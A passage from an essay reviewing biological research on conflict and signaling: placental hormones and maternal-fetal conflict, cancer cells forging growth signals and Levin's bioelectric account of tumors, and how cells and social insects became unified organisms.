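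The example above suggests why one copy would become inactive. Suppose the growth factor determines how much the fetus takes, and the father's copy does best at 10 units while the mother's copy does best at 8. If the father's copy makes enough for 10, anything the mother's copy adds moves the total further from 8, so selection favors a maternal copy that makes none. If mother and fetus only cooperated, there would be no obvious reason for a gene's activity to depend on which parent it came from, so imprinting is the best evidence for conflict. Not every gene fits this explanation neatly. *Fundamental and unique roles of PLAC1* describes a rat gene that, when inherited from the mother, restrains the main source of placental hormones, as the theory predicts, but also helps placental cells invade her tissue.

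In *Fetal manipulation of maternal metabolism*, Lopez-Tello, Yong and colleagues (2023) connected imprinting to hormones. They deleted the father's copy of *Igf2* only in the hormone-making cells of the mouse placenta, across whole litters. In control litters they deleted the mother's copy, which is normally silent. The altered placentas were normal in size and structure, but the mothers did not become insulin resistant as pregnant mice usually do. Late in pregnancy, the fetuses were 9% lighter than the controls and had 33% less glucose in their blood.

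The experiment shows that a gene active only when inherited from the father controls how much glucose the mother makes available, but not that she would be better off without the signal. Her insulin-producing cells also failed to multiply, so the placental hormones apparently trigger both the insulin resistance and her compensation for it.

### GDF15 and pregnancy sickness

About 70% of pregnancies involve nausea or vomiting. In about 1%, the sickness is severe enough to cause dehydration and weight loss, a condition called hyperemesis gravidarum. Recent genetic studies implicate the hormone GDF15, though doctors long blamed chorionic gonadotropin. Cells throughout the body release GDF15 when stressed, and it causes nausea through a receptor in the brainstem.

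Fejzo, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *GDF15 linked to maternal risk of nausea and vomiting during pregnancy*, used a common genetic variant that slightly alters the hormone GDF15 to trace where it came from. When the mother carried both versions of the gene and the fetus carried only one, the version that only she could make was typically 0.6% of the total in her blood. Doubling that to account for her other copy puts her share at little more than 1%, with the rest coming from the fetus and placenta.

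Women with more GDF15 in their blood were more likely to vomit, yet genetic variants that lower a woman's own GDF15 raise her risk of severe sickness. One rare variant cuts the level outside pregnancy by more than half and raises the risk at least tenfold. Fejzo and colleagues' explanation is that women used to low levels react more strongly when the fetal hormone arrives. They also surveyed women with beta thalassemia, a blood disorder that keeps GDF15 very high throughout life. About 5% reported any nausea or vomiting in pregnancy, compared with more than 60% of similar women without the disorder.

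Experiments on mice support this explanation. A large dose of GDF15 normally makes mice eat much less, but it had a much weaker effect on mice given a long-acting form three days earlier. Mice born without the hormone ate less after a small dose that did not affect ordinary mice.

Svenningsen, Ostenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Early pregnancy GDF15 trajectories*, followed 152 normal pregnancies. The typical level of the hormone GDF15 rose from 630 picograms per milliliter in week 4 to about 16,000 in week 9, then leveled off. Nausea peaked around week 8 and declined although the hormone stayed high, as one would expect if women become less sensitive to it. *GFRAL genetic variations and circulating GFRAL in hyperemesis gravidarum* proposes that cells become less sensitive by shedding the part of the receptor that detects the hormone. By week 8, levels in women with severe sickness overlapped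 with those in normal pregnancies, so the level alone doesn't explain who becomes very ill.

Crespi (2024), in *Nausea, vomiting and conflict in pregnancy*, argues that fetuses benefit from more GDF15 than is best for their mothers. He proposes that the hormone helps the placenta invade the uterus and, by suppressing the mother's appetite, makes her body release stored nutrients. Consistent with this, women who vomit during pregnancy miscarry less often. But Svenningsen and colleagues found that GDF15 was lower and rose more slowly in pregnancies that ended early, and a failing embryo may make less of the hormone. Low GDF15 would then be a cue that the pregnancy is failing rather than the cause of the failure. Stadtmauer also notes that researchers have found at least eight people with no working copy of the GDF15 gene, and no evidence that they are infertile.

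The hormone's evolutionary history looks more like escalation. According to Stadtmauer, the placentas of apes and Old World monkeys make 100 to 1,000 times as much GDF15 as those of rodents, while the placenta of the one New World monkey studied makes little. Conflict should also have led mothers to evolve resistance to the hormone. But their loss of sensitivity after exposure probably didn't evolve to counter the fetus, because mice lose sensitivity too, and their placentas make very little GDF15.

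Nausea may therefore be only a side effect of a hormone with another job in the placenta. A fetus does not gain from severe sickness, which more than doubles the rate of miscarriage. The evidence so far shows that a fetal hormone makes mothers ill, but conflict remains a plausible but unproved reason. GDF15 from the placenta may not even be a signal in the sense used here. The brainstem's response to it is older than the placental supply and helps animals avoid toxins. If mothers have not adapted that response to pregnancy, the fetus is triggering a response that evolved for another purpose.

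### The case for coadaptation

Some biologists think that placental hormones mostly serve coadaptation, in which mother and fetus evolved to fit each other's needs. *Neuroendocrine crosstalk between sex and metabolic hormones* describes how placental lactogen makes the mother resist insulin but also increases the number of her insulin-producing cells and prepares her breasts for milk. If the hormone had evolved only to raise the mother's glucose, we would not expect it to strengthen the response that lowers glucose. According to *The placental maturation inflection point*, placental lactogen levels also rise with the size of the placenta and the baby's birthweight, so the hormone could be an honest signal of how much demand the mother's body should prepare for. A defender of Haig can reply that mothers may have evolved to use a manipulative hormone as a warning.

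Women have had normal pregnancies with fetuses that lacked the genes for placental lactogen. Crespi compares this to a tug of war in which both sides drop the rope. But the missing genes remove only the fetus's pull. If the mother's resistance were fixed, she would win and the baby would be small. The comparison therefore works only if her resistance relaxes when the hormone is absent, as her extra insulin production could. Under the coadaptation account, related hormones replace the missing one. Both accounts can explain the normal babies, although the usual gram of placental lactogen a day is clearly more than a healthy pregnancy requires.

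Silencing the hormone in sheep had a larger effect. *Impact of Chorionic Somatomammotropin In Vivo RNA Interference Phenotype* reports stunted fetuses and placentas in some pregnancies. The result may not apply to people because, as Haig points out, sheep and other ruminants make placental hormones from genes related to prolactin, while monkeys and apes use genes related to growth hormone.

Stadtmauer, Basanta and colleagues (2025), in *Cell type and cell signalling innovations underlying mammalian pregnancy*, tested for escalation more broadly. They measured gene activity where the placenta and uterus meet in six mammals, from opossums to humans. If mothers evolve resistance, their cells should make less of a receptor in species where the fetus makes more of the matching hormone. A few hormone-receptor pairs followed this pattern, most notably *IGF2* and its growth-promoting receptor, but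 there was no general trend. When extra copies of the placental lactogen genes evolved, mothers instead made more of the receptor.

This counts against escalation as a general rule, but a test with only six species has little power. Even the *IGF2* result was borderline at best after correcting for the number of pairs tested. Mothers could also resist in ways that gene activity doesn't reveal, such as by having receptors that bind a hormone less tightly.

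Stadtmauer and colleagues did confirm a different prediction of signaling theory. If the fetus can make a hormone that the mother's own tissues use to communicate, her body can't tell whether the signal came from her or the fetus. Selection should therefore favor hormones that only one of them makes, and such hormones were more common than expected by chance.

### What would separate the two accounts

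High hormone levels and healthy babies without the hormone fit both accounts. These comparisons would tell them apart.

| Comparison | Conflict predicts | Coadaptation predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly reduce the fetal hormone and count the mother's surviving offspring over her lifetime | This fetus does worse, but the mother's total rises | Both do worse |
| Compare related species whose females have one mate or several | More hormone and more resistance where females have several | No consistent difference |
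| Cross a population with strong fetal signals and strong resistance with one where both are weak | Large fetuses when the father comes from the strong population, small ones when the mother does | Poor fit in both crosses, with no consistent effect on size |

In the example with invented numbers, when the transfer falls from 8 units to 6, the fetus loses 6 and the later children gain 8, so the mother gains overall. When it falls from 6 to 4, the fetus loses 10 and the later children still gain only 8, so she loses overall. Both accounts predict that a mother loses if the transfer falls far enough, so an experiment can only distinguish them if the reduction is small. Lopez-Tello and colleagues removed nearly all of the *Igf2* from the hormone-making cells and measured the harm to the fetuses. A better test would remove only part of it and follow the mothers through their later litters.

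## Cancer: cells that forge and ignore growth signals

The cells of one body descend from a single fertilized egg and carry almost identical genes, so they should have much less reason to mislead each other than a mother and her fetus, who share only some of their genes. Yet in cancer, some cells multiply at the expense of the rest and invade other tissues. Many of the changes that make this possible alter the signals that cells send or how they respond to signals.

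### How healthy tissue controls division

A normal cell needs more than food to divide. *Toward precision medicine of breast cancer* explains that it also needs growth factors, proteins that reach it from outside. A growth factor binds to a receptor on the cell's surface and sets off a chain of reactions inside. The chain includes RAS, a protein that switches on when the receptor is active and normally switches off soon afterward.

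Other signals hold division back. TGF-beta, another protein that cells release, stops many kinds of cell from dividing. Healthy cells in a dish also stop dividing once neighbors surround them. A protein called RB blocks division from inside the cell, and *Mitochondrial micro RNAs* notes that many kinds of cancer inactivate it. Neighbors and immune cells can also trigger a cell's built-in program for killing itself. Many cells start this program on their own if survival signals stop arriving.

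These signals have little protection against fraud. Growth factors work in tiny amounts, and a receptor responds in the same way whichever cell made them. They resemble the "conspiratorial whispers" that Krebs and Dawkins expected between parties whose interests agree. One safeguard is that a normal cell whose RAS is unusually active often stops dividing permanently, which is one reason a single mutation rarely causes cancer.

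### Forging, ignoring and suppressing

In 2000 the biologists Douglas Hanahan and Robert Weinberg listed six abilities, or hallmarks, that cells acquire on the way to cancer. *DNA Damage, Mutagenesis and Cancer* describes them as growing without growth signals, resisting signals to stop, avoiding programmed death, dividing without limit, attracting blood vessels and invading other tissues. Hanahan and Weinberg added evasion of the immune system in 2011. Several of these hallmarks are failures of signaling.

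| Change in the tumor cell | What the signal normally does | Type of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It makes growth factor for its own receptors | Prompts division when the tissue needs new cells | Forging |
| It has too many growth factor receptors, or its receptors are stuck on | Reports growth factor outside the cell | Forging |
| Its RAS is locked in the active state | Relays the receptors' report | Forging |
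| It has lost working receptors for TGF-beta | Halts division | Ignoring |
| It displays PD-L1 | Restrains T cells, which might otherwise damage healthy tissue | Suppressing |
| It displays extra CD47 | Stops macrophages, the immune system's scavengers, from eating healthy cells | Suppressing |

Some tumor cells make both the growth factor TGF-alpha and its receptor, EGFR, and so stimulate themselves. *Integrating the hallmarks of cancer into autophagy* adds that other tumor cells prompt nearby normal cells to supply growth factors. "Forging" fits the second case better because the false call for growth deceives a separate cell.

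Extra receptors make a cell respond to traces of growth factor. If a cell divides once growth factor occupies 1,000 of its receptors, a cell with 20,000 receptors needs 5% of them occupied, while a cell with 2 million needs only 0.05%. Locked RAS removes the need for growth factor altogether. In 1987 Meg Trahey and Frank McCormick injected RAS into frog egg cells and found that a protein there made normal RAS switch off more than 200 times as fast but had no effect on two common mutants.

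Loss of the TGF-beta receptor is especially common in colorectal tumors that cannot repair a certain kind of DNA copying error. In 1995 Ramon Parsons and colleagues found mutations in the receptor's gene in 100 of 111 such tumors. The gene contains a run of ten identical DNA letters, where these errors happen easily, so the advantage these mutations give the tumor does not fully explain the high rate.

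PD-L1 and CD47 mark a cell as one of the body's own. This is true of a tumor cell, but the immune system also treats the cell as harmless. Martin Reck and colleagues tested how much PD-L1 matters in a 2016 trial of 305 lung cancer patients whose tumors displayed a lot of it. Some received chemotherapy and the others an antibody that keeps T cells from responding to PD-L1. The median time before the cancer progressed or the patient died was 6.0 months with chemotherapy and 10.3 months with the antibody. Antibodies against CD47 have a weaker record. The drug company Gilead stopped its late-stage trials of one, magrolimab, after it failed to extend patients' lives.

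The biologist Yuri Lazebnik has pointed out that benign tumors share the first five of the original six hallmarks of cancer. Forged and ignored growth signals therefore explain a tumor's growth better than its spread.

### How cells in one body come to have different interests

A cell can make errors copying its DNA each time it divides. *Use of signals of positive and negative selection to distinguish cancer genes* explains that damage to the systems that maintain the genome makes further harmful changes more likely. Most mutations have no effect, but a few help a cell leave more descendants than its neighbors.

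A small growth advantage is enough to produce a tumor. Suppose that in each round a cell either becomes two dividing cells or stops dividing for good. In healthy tissue the two outcomes are equally likely, so the number of dividing cells stays level. If a mutation raises the chance of dividing to 52.5%, the new lineage still dies out about 90% of the time, because its first few cells may all stop. If it survives, it grows by about 5% a round and reaches a billion cells, a lump about a centimeter across, after some 380 rounds. At one round a week, that takes about seven years.

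Such competition goes on in healthy people too. In 2018 Iñigo Martincorena and colleagues sequenced small samples of esophagus from nine people without esophageal cancer. In the middle-aged and older donors, cells with mutations in the gene *NOTCH1* made up between 12% and 80% of the tissue. A lineage can therefore spread widely without forming a tumor.

A tumor cell has interests only in the sense that selection favors some cell lineages over others within one body. Most of its genes have copies in the body's eggs or sperm, so over many generations selection favors versions of those genes that make a damaged cell kill itself. A new mutation in the tumor has no such copies, so offspring don't inherit it, and it spreads only if the cells that carry it out-multiply others. The conflict is thus partly between genes in the same cell, as it was with imprinted genes in the fetus. The mutation normally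 disappears when the body dies, but the cells of one venereal tumor of dogs pass from dog to dog during mating and have outlived the first dog by thousands of years.

Tumor cells' interests also diverge from one another. In 2012 Luis Diaz and colleagues studied 24 people with colorectal cancer who were taking an antibody that blocks EGFR. Their tumors had shown no mutation in *KRAS*, one of the genes for RAS, but *KRAS* mutations later appeared in the blood of nine patients, typically five to six months into treatment. The drug had blocked a growth signal at the receptor, and cells that forged the same signal downstream took over. Three of the nine had more than one *KRAS* mutation, so several lineages had become resistant separately.

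### Levin's case for reconnecting cells

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, thinks that cancer is at root a failure of communication. Tiny channels called gap junctions let charged atoms and small molecules pass directly between neighboring cells. Every cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, and gap junctions allow whole tissues to form voltage patterns. In the 2024 talk *The Bioelectric Basis of Morphogenetic Intelligence*, Levin argues that cells connected this way can pursue goals too large for any one of them. When a salamander loses part of a leg, for example, its cells rebuild the leg and stop when it is complete.

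On this view, cancer begins when cells disconnect from the network and treat the rest of the body as their surroundings. *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* describes this as the boundary of the self shrinking from an organ to a single cell. If so, reconnecting the cells should restore the larger self, even if their mutations remain. Tufts Now's *With Living Robots, Scientists Unlock Cells' Power to Heal* (2024) quotes Levin as saying that reconnected cells "no longer just want to make copies of themselves."

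Levin also argues that gap junctions differ from the channels in earlier sections. A growth factor arrives from outside, so a cell can respond to it or not. But *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* points out that when a burst of calcium passes through a gap junction, nothing marks where it came from. The second cell can't treat it as another cell's message because it looks exactly like an internal event. If enough signals pass between two cells this way, there is no longer a clear sender and receiver. This is a serious challenge to the argument against unification by communication, which assumes that the parties on either side of the channel remain separate.

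The main evidence comes from frogs. Chernet and Levin (2014), in *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, injected embryos with RNA for an oncogene, a gene that promotes cancer, and made cells elsewhere in the embryo more negative inside, either by adding ion channels or by raising the chloride level in the water. The share of tadpoles with tumors fell by 29% to 44%, depending on the oncogene and the method, even though the cancer-promoting protein was often still plainly present. In a later experiment, the oncogene *KRAS* alone caused tumors in 35% of tadpoles. At that rate, the 37.5% reduction that high chloride produced with *KRAS* would lower the number of tadpoles with tumors from 35 in 100 to about 22.

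In *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis* (2016), Chernet, Adams and colleagues gave the oncogene-bearing cells proteins that move charge across the membrane when light hits them. A day of light reduced the number of tadpoles with tumors by 32% for one protein and 31% for another. Light applied after tumors had formed made the tumors more likely to disappear.

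Disturbed signals can also make normal cells behave like cancer. *Beyond Neurons* describes tadpoles in which researchers made certain "instructor" cells less electrically negative. Pigment cells with no mutations then multiplied and invaded the blood vessels and brain, and changing instructor cells in the head was enough to transform pigment cells in the tail. This fits tissue organization field theory, which treats mutations as a consequence of cancer rather than its cause and is a premise of *A computational model of organism development and carcinogenesis*. The experiment shows that cells can become invasive without a mutation. However, the pigment cells' interests may not have changed, since the cells may have been responding normally to a false signal.

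### When connection helps the tumor

Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015), in *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, found that cutting gap junctions produced fewer tumors and adding them produced more, the opposite of what we would expect if disconnection caused cancer. To check whether tumors caused by *KRAS* had lost contact with the body, they first injected a dye small enough to pass through gap junctions. The dye spread from the tumor into healthy tissue in all five tadpoles tested.

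They then blocked gap junctions in different places. Normally, 35% of the tadpoles had tumors. That share fell by 6.6 percentage points when they blocked junctions on the side with the oncogene, by 15.8 points on the opposite side, and by 5.8 points on both sides. Adding junctions on the opposite side or throughout the embryo raised the share by 6.4 to 11.4 points. They concluded that cells with the oncogene use the network to form tumors, and suggested isolating such cells as a treatment.

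Chernet and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which the left and right sides of the embryo signal each other to slow cell division. Cells with blocked junctions signal more strongly, which protects the other side. Many of the model's assumptions came after the results, but it also made a new prediction that blocking distant junctions would matter more across the left-right axis than between back and belly. As predicted, tumor rates were 20.5% across the left-right axis and 32.4% between back and belly. A defender of Levin can therefore say that the voltage pattern matters and that more junctions can disrupt it. That reply is reasonable, but it means giving up the simple claim that connection suppresses tumors, because the effect depends on which signals pass through the junctions.

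Research on mammals is just as mixed. Chernet and colleagues cite a finding that mice lacking one gap junction protein develop 25 times as many spontaneous liver tumors. *Nanotechnology and Cancer Bioelectricity* reports that a lack of gap junctions is associated with more invasion in one cancer cell line, but that junctions between tumor cells and astrocytes, a type of brain cell, help cancer spread in the brain. *Cancer*, a review of 26 studies by Desoyer, Šupe and colleagues (2026), puts the voltage of cancer cells at roughly −10 to −50 millivolts, compared with −50 to −90 for mature or resting cells, but it also describes tumors as electrically coupled systems. Some brain tumors form synapses with neurons, whose activity makes the tumors grow faster.

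Making cells more negative does not always help either. Desoyer and colleagues note that it can slow division while making cells more mobile. Thurber, Nelson and colleagues, including Levin, report faster tumor growth after activating a potassium channel in breast cells (*IK channel activation increases tumor growth and induces differential behavioral responses*, 2017).

The voltage treatments may also work without reconnecting the cells. Chernet and Levin traced the long-distance effect in tadpoles to butyrate, a small molecule that bacteria in the tadpole apparently make. In their model, voltage controls how much butyrate crosses cell membranes, and butyrate changes which genes are active. A tumor could stop growing in response to butyrate without its cells taking on the goals of an organ.

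Mathews, Kuchling and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to human cells in *Ion Channel Drugs Suppress Cancer Phenotype in NG108-15 and U87 Cells*. They screened 47 drugs and combinations on a rodent cell line and tested some of them on human glioblastoma, a deadly brain cancer. The most effective slowed division, pushed cells toward permanent arrest and switched on some markers of mature cells. But permanent arrest is not normal behavior, and cells in a dish have no organ to rejoin. Several of the best combinations also included pantoprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid. *The electrical tumor microenvironment* reports that drugs of this class have been associated with worse outcomes in glioblastoma patients, although this doesn't prove that the drugs did harm.

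### Cells that are reconnected but still mutated

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "goal". For Levin, a cell's goal is the state its feedback loops restore, like the setting on a thermostat, and signals can change it. If reconnected cells work toward building an organ, the claim that goals are fixed is false in this sense. In the evolutionary sense, reconnecting a mutated cell changes much less, because a descendant that broke the connection and multiplied would still leave more copies of itself.

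The two accounts therefore make different predictions about cells that keep a permanent mutation.

| Test | Levin's account predicts | Selection among lineages predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add gap junctions between a tumor and healthy tissue | Fewer or smaller tumors | Either result, depending on which signals pass |
| Keep mutated cells connected for a few divisions | Normal behavior | Normal behavior, if the signals still control division |
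| Keep them connected for hundreds of divisions | Continued normal behavior | Lineages that disconnect or stop responding take over |

The 2015 frog experiment counts against Levin's account on the first test. The second test cannot distinguish between the accounts, so tadpoles that carry an active oncogene but have no tumor are weaker evidence for a restored self than they seem.

On the third test, the best evidence for Levin's view predates his own work. In 1975 Beatrice Mintz and Karl Illmensee put cells from a mouse tumor into early mouse embryos. The cells helped build normal tissues, and in one mouse they produced working sperm. But this kind of tumor can arise when an ordinary embryo grows in the wrong place, and the cells had nearly normal chromosomes, so they may have had no mutation that favored escape.

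Levin suggests that reconnecting tumor cells might avoid the resistance that evolves when doctors try to kill them, but selection could also favor cells that resist reconnection. If one new cell in ten million acquires a mutation that closes its gap junctions, a billion reconnected cells would include about 100 that could escape, much as cells with *KRAS* mutations escaped the EGFR antibody. The frog experiments can't show whether this would happen, because the researchers injected the oncogene as RNA, which breaks down and which cells don't copy when they divide. A proper test would use a permanent mutation and follow the reconnected cells long enough for rare resistant cells to multiply.

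## What aligned the interests of cells and insects that became one organism

A body can keep billions of cells working together for decades, although any of them might start a tumor. Evolution has produced this kind of unity several times, in events biologists call major transitions. Single cells gave rise to animals and plants, solitary insects gave rise to colonies in which most members never breed, and free-living bacteria became mitochondria, the structures that supply our cells with energy. These transitions are the closest thing in nature to unification, so studying them is a way to check what must be in place before separate agents become one.

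*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions for a major transition. Members must have lost the ability to reproduce outside the group, and conflict among them must be low enough that selection shapes the group as if it were a single organism. On their account, a cooperative group forms first. Its members then specialize, come to depend on one another and evolve signals that coordinate the whole group. West and colleagues consider communication necessary and expect it to stay honest mainly because close relatives share interests.

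This definition includes low conflict, so no evidence could refute the claim that transitions need it. Biologists can test the narrower claim that members lose the ability to live apart only in groups that form in a way that removes conflict.

### Starting again from one cell

Humans and many other animals begin life as a single cell. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, explain how this bottleneck stops selfish mutations from building up over the generations. Suppose a tenth of the cells that could found new bodies carry a mutation that makes them multiply at the expense of other cells. If each new body grows from one cell, a tenth of the offspring consist entirely of mutant cells and probably fail, while the rest have none. If each new body grows from a random lump of 100 cells, only about one in 38,000 starts without mutants, and the mutation can keep spreading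 inside all the others.

*Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Fisher, Cornwallis and West, 2013) compared 168 species that form groups of cells, from bacteria to dogs. In 149 of them, cells stay together after they divide, so the group is a clone. In the other 19, separate cells gather and may be genetically different. Of the 12 lineages with clonal groups, nine had become obligately multicellular, meaning they can't complete their life cycle as single cells. None of the five lineages that form groups by gathering had done so. If how groups form made no difference, all nine would fall among the clonal lineages only about one time in 110.

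Species with clonal groups also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. Their groups were about 100 times larger, but this difference could be due to chance because there were so few lineages.

Fisher and colleagues inferred relatedness from how each group forms, and low conflict from high relatedness, without measuring conflict itself. Slime molds suggest that even a small shortfall in relatedness may matter. These single-celled amoebae gather in harsh conditions and build a stalk topped with spores, and the cells in the stalk die. According to Howe and colleagues, the gathering cells of one species have an average relatedness of 0.98, yet some lineages still get more than their share of the spores. Slime molds never became obligately multicellular, perhaps because of this remaining conflict, or perhaps because amoebae that feed well alone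 had little to gain from a permanent body.

There are also exceptions of the opposite kind, in which offspring start from many cells. Hydras bud, and many worms, sea stars and anemones can split in two. Laboratory strains of one flatworm have reproduced only by splitting for decades and seem to function as well as sexual strains. Howe and colleagues suggest that an occasional single-cell generation may be enough to remove selfish mutations. Budding and splitting are so widespread that the first animals may have done both, although those animals had few cells and so few chances for mutation.

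### A worker's brothers and sisters

Insect workers are not clones, so their colonies need a different explanation. Boomsma (2009), in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality*, starts from Hamilton's rule, the standard condition for altruism to evolve. If a daughter can raise *b* extra siblings by giving up *c* offspring of her own, selection favors helping when

*b* × (relatedness to siblings) > *c* × (relatedness to offspring).

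A daughter's relatedness to her own offspring is 0.5. If her mother mated with one male for life, her average relatedness to her siblings is also 0.5, so the two terms cancel and helping evolves whenever *b* exceeds *c*. Each additional mate makes siblings more likely to have different fathers. With *n* mates who father equal shares of the offspring, average relatedness falls to 0.25 + 0.25/*n*.

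| Mother's mates | Average relatedness to siblings | Extra siblings a helper must raise per offspring forgone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | more than 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.375 | more than 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.275 | more than 1.82 |

Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues (2008), in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, tested this idea on eusocial insects, in which some individuals raise the young of others instead of breeding. They collected data on how often females mate in 267 species of bees, wasps and ants, and used the insects' family tree to infer how their ancestors mated. Eusociality had arisen independently in eight of the lineages they studied, and in all eight the ancestral females mated with a single male.

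In Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, the biologist E. O. Wilson objected that the study lacked data on many lineages that never became eusocial. If half of all solitary lineages mated singly, eight out of eight would happen by chance one time in 256, but if 80% did, about one time in six. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, writes that no study has found multiple mating to be more than a fringe phenomenon in several groups of bees and wasps. Boomsma uses this to argue against a model in which helping evolves despite multiple mating, but it also makes eight out of eight less surprising.

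Another result from Hughes and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares eusocial species only with one another. Queens had more than two effective mates (a count adjusted for some males fathering more offspring than others) only in species whose workers had lost the ability to mate and head a colony. Relatedness apparently fell only after workers could no longer breed as queens. The data can't show whether monogamy came before eusociality or evolved along with it.

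Monogamy may not be necessary for helping to evolve. In the model in *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*, helping can evolve even if females mate with two or three males, provided colonies grow fast enough. At the growth rate observed in a living species of paper wasp, helping could have evolved only if females mated with a single male.

Monogamy also aligns interests less completely than a single-cell start does. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, points out that a worker may be indifferent between raising siblings and raising her own offspring, but not about who should replace the queen. She would be related by 0.5 to her own daughters and by only 0.375 to a full sister's. In a clone, every cell is related to every other by 1, so which cells reproduce makes no genetic difference. Boomsma argues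 that conflict played almost no part in the origin of eusocial colonies, because the founding families were closed to outside mates. Bourke doubts this, since females of many solitary species mate near their nests and could have returned to take over.

### Policing

Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, so workers are related to one another by only about 0.3. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many should do so if nobody stops them. Each additional layer gains a chance of replacing other males with her own sons, but the colony loses a worker. In large colonies where workers' relatedness to one another is *r*, these effects balance when the share of workers laying eggs is

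(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*).

Theory predicts that if workers did not destroy each other's eggs, 14% of workers would lay eggs when the queen mated once, 33% when she mated twice and 54% in the honeybee. In fact, fewer than one honeybee worker in a thousand lays eggs while the queen is alive, mainly because workers eat eggs laid by other workers.

Relatedness explains why workers stop each other from laying eggs. A worker is related by 0.5 to her own sons, 0.25 to the queen's sons and, if the queen mated ten times, only 0.15 on average to another worker's sons. She therefore does best if she lays eggs and no other worker does. But when every worker stops the others from laying, few workers gain by trying.

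*Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp. It measured how effective policing was by how much worse worker-laid eggs survived than queen-laid ones. Fewer workers had active ovaries in species with more effective policing, with a correlation of −0.94. The table lists half of these species.

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers laying, queen present | Workers laying, no queen |
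| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| *Polistes chinensis*, a paper wasp | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

Policing stops when a colony loses its queen, and in honeybees the share of workers that lay eggs then rises about 500-fold. Across all ten species, fewer workers laid eggs in queenless colonies when they were more closely related, as Hamilton's rule predicts. The pattern was reversed while the queen was alive, because the least related workers policed each other most effectively. Losing the queen made no difference to egg-laying in the Norwegian wasp, however. It also removes the source of new siblings, so comparing colonies with and without a queen doesn't isolate the effect of policing.

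Honeybee workers decide which larvae become queens by controlling their food, and only about one female in 10,000 becomes one. In stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, larvae grow up in identical sealed cells, where workers can't control their development. Up to 20% of females become queens, the share that theory predicts if larvae choose for themselves, and the workers kill the surplus.

Over many generations, policing can lead workers to stop trying to cheat. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, call this acquiescence. A worker that stops laying eggs has the same relatives as before, but laying no longer benefits her. By the first section's rough test, a policed colony is not fully unified, since a worker could still gain if her eggs passed for the queen's. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that escape policing, possibly because the eggs chemically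 mimic a queen's.

Policing probably did not start eusociality. Ratnieks and Wenseleers found little evidence that coercion had a significant role at the origin, and sophisticated coercion makes sense only in an existing colony. West and colleagues likewise give policing a limited role, except in some bees, wasps and ants.

### Partners that share no ancestors

A cell and its mitochondria descend from different species, so relatedness can't explain their union. West and colleagues think shared reproduction aligned their interests instead. A mitochondrion that can't move between hosts leaves more descendants only if its host does. Most species also inherit mitochondria from one parent, which keeps different lineages from competing inside the same cell.

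This arrangement aligns interests only to the extent that the genes are passed on together. Suppose a plant produces 100 seeds and its pollen fathers another 100. A mutation in its mitochondria, which are passed on through seeds but not pollen, stops pollen production, and the plant uses the freed resources to make ten more seeds. The mitochondrial genes now reach 110 seeds instead of 100. A gene in the nucleus, which has an even chance of getting into each seed, drops from an expected 100 copies to 55. West and colleagues note that selection on such mitochondrial genes does make some plants male-sterile, so the mitochondria and nucleus still conflict despite their long and close union.

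Partners that hosts pick up from their surroundings have remained separate organisms. Soybeans cut off resources to root bacteria that fail to supply nitrogen, and certain squid eliminate bacterial partners that don't glow. The squid and their bacteria coordinate closely. Light and molecules from the bacteria regulate squid genes, and the glow peaks when the squid most need camouflage. But the squid can grow and reproduce without the bacteria, and bacteria that cheat can still spread.

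Mitochondria are weaker evidence than insects or clonal cells, because they originated too long ago for anyone to observe the order of events. Among living bacteria, lineages that changed from parasites into helpful partners also tended to lose the ability to spread between hosts. That fits the theory, but a bacterium could also lose this ability because it had already become dependent on its host. West and colleagues acknowledge that no formal theory explains how conflict between species disappears.

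### Whether signals came before or after

Simple signals came long before these transitions. Many bacteria release small molecules and, once enough have built up, make substances that help the whole group. West and colleagues cite experiments in which selection favored this signaling when relatedness was high and disfavored it when relatedness was low. Bacterial films, slime molds and human societies all rely on signals, but West and colleagues classify all three as groups that have not made a major transition. Other signals came later, such as the honeybee's waggle dance, which directs nestmates to food and would be useless to a solitary bee.

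Better information can also create conflict. In a colony whose queen has mated several times, a worker is related by 0.75 to her full sisters and 0.25 to her half-sisters, so she would gain by raising full sisters as the new queens. Bourke explains that workers don't act on this conflict because they can't tell full sisters from half-sisters. A reliable signal of each larva's father would give them a reason to fight over which larvae to raise.

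None of the comparative studies recorded how much the animals or cells communicated, so they can't rule out that communication contributed. The effect of starting from a single cell is especially hard to interpret, because it makes the cells nearly identical but, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge, also gives them a shared developmental history, which may make coordination easier. The insect evidence helps separate the effect of relatedness from that of easier coordination. Howe and colleagues report that mixed parentage can improve the division of labor in a colony, so if ease of coordination had been decisive, multiple mating should have been common when these colonies first evolved.

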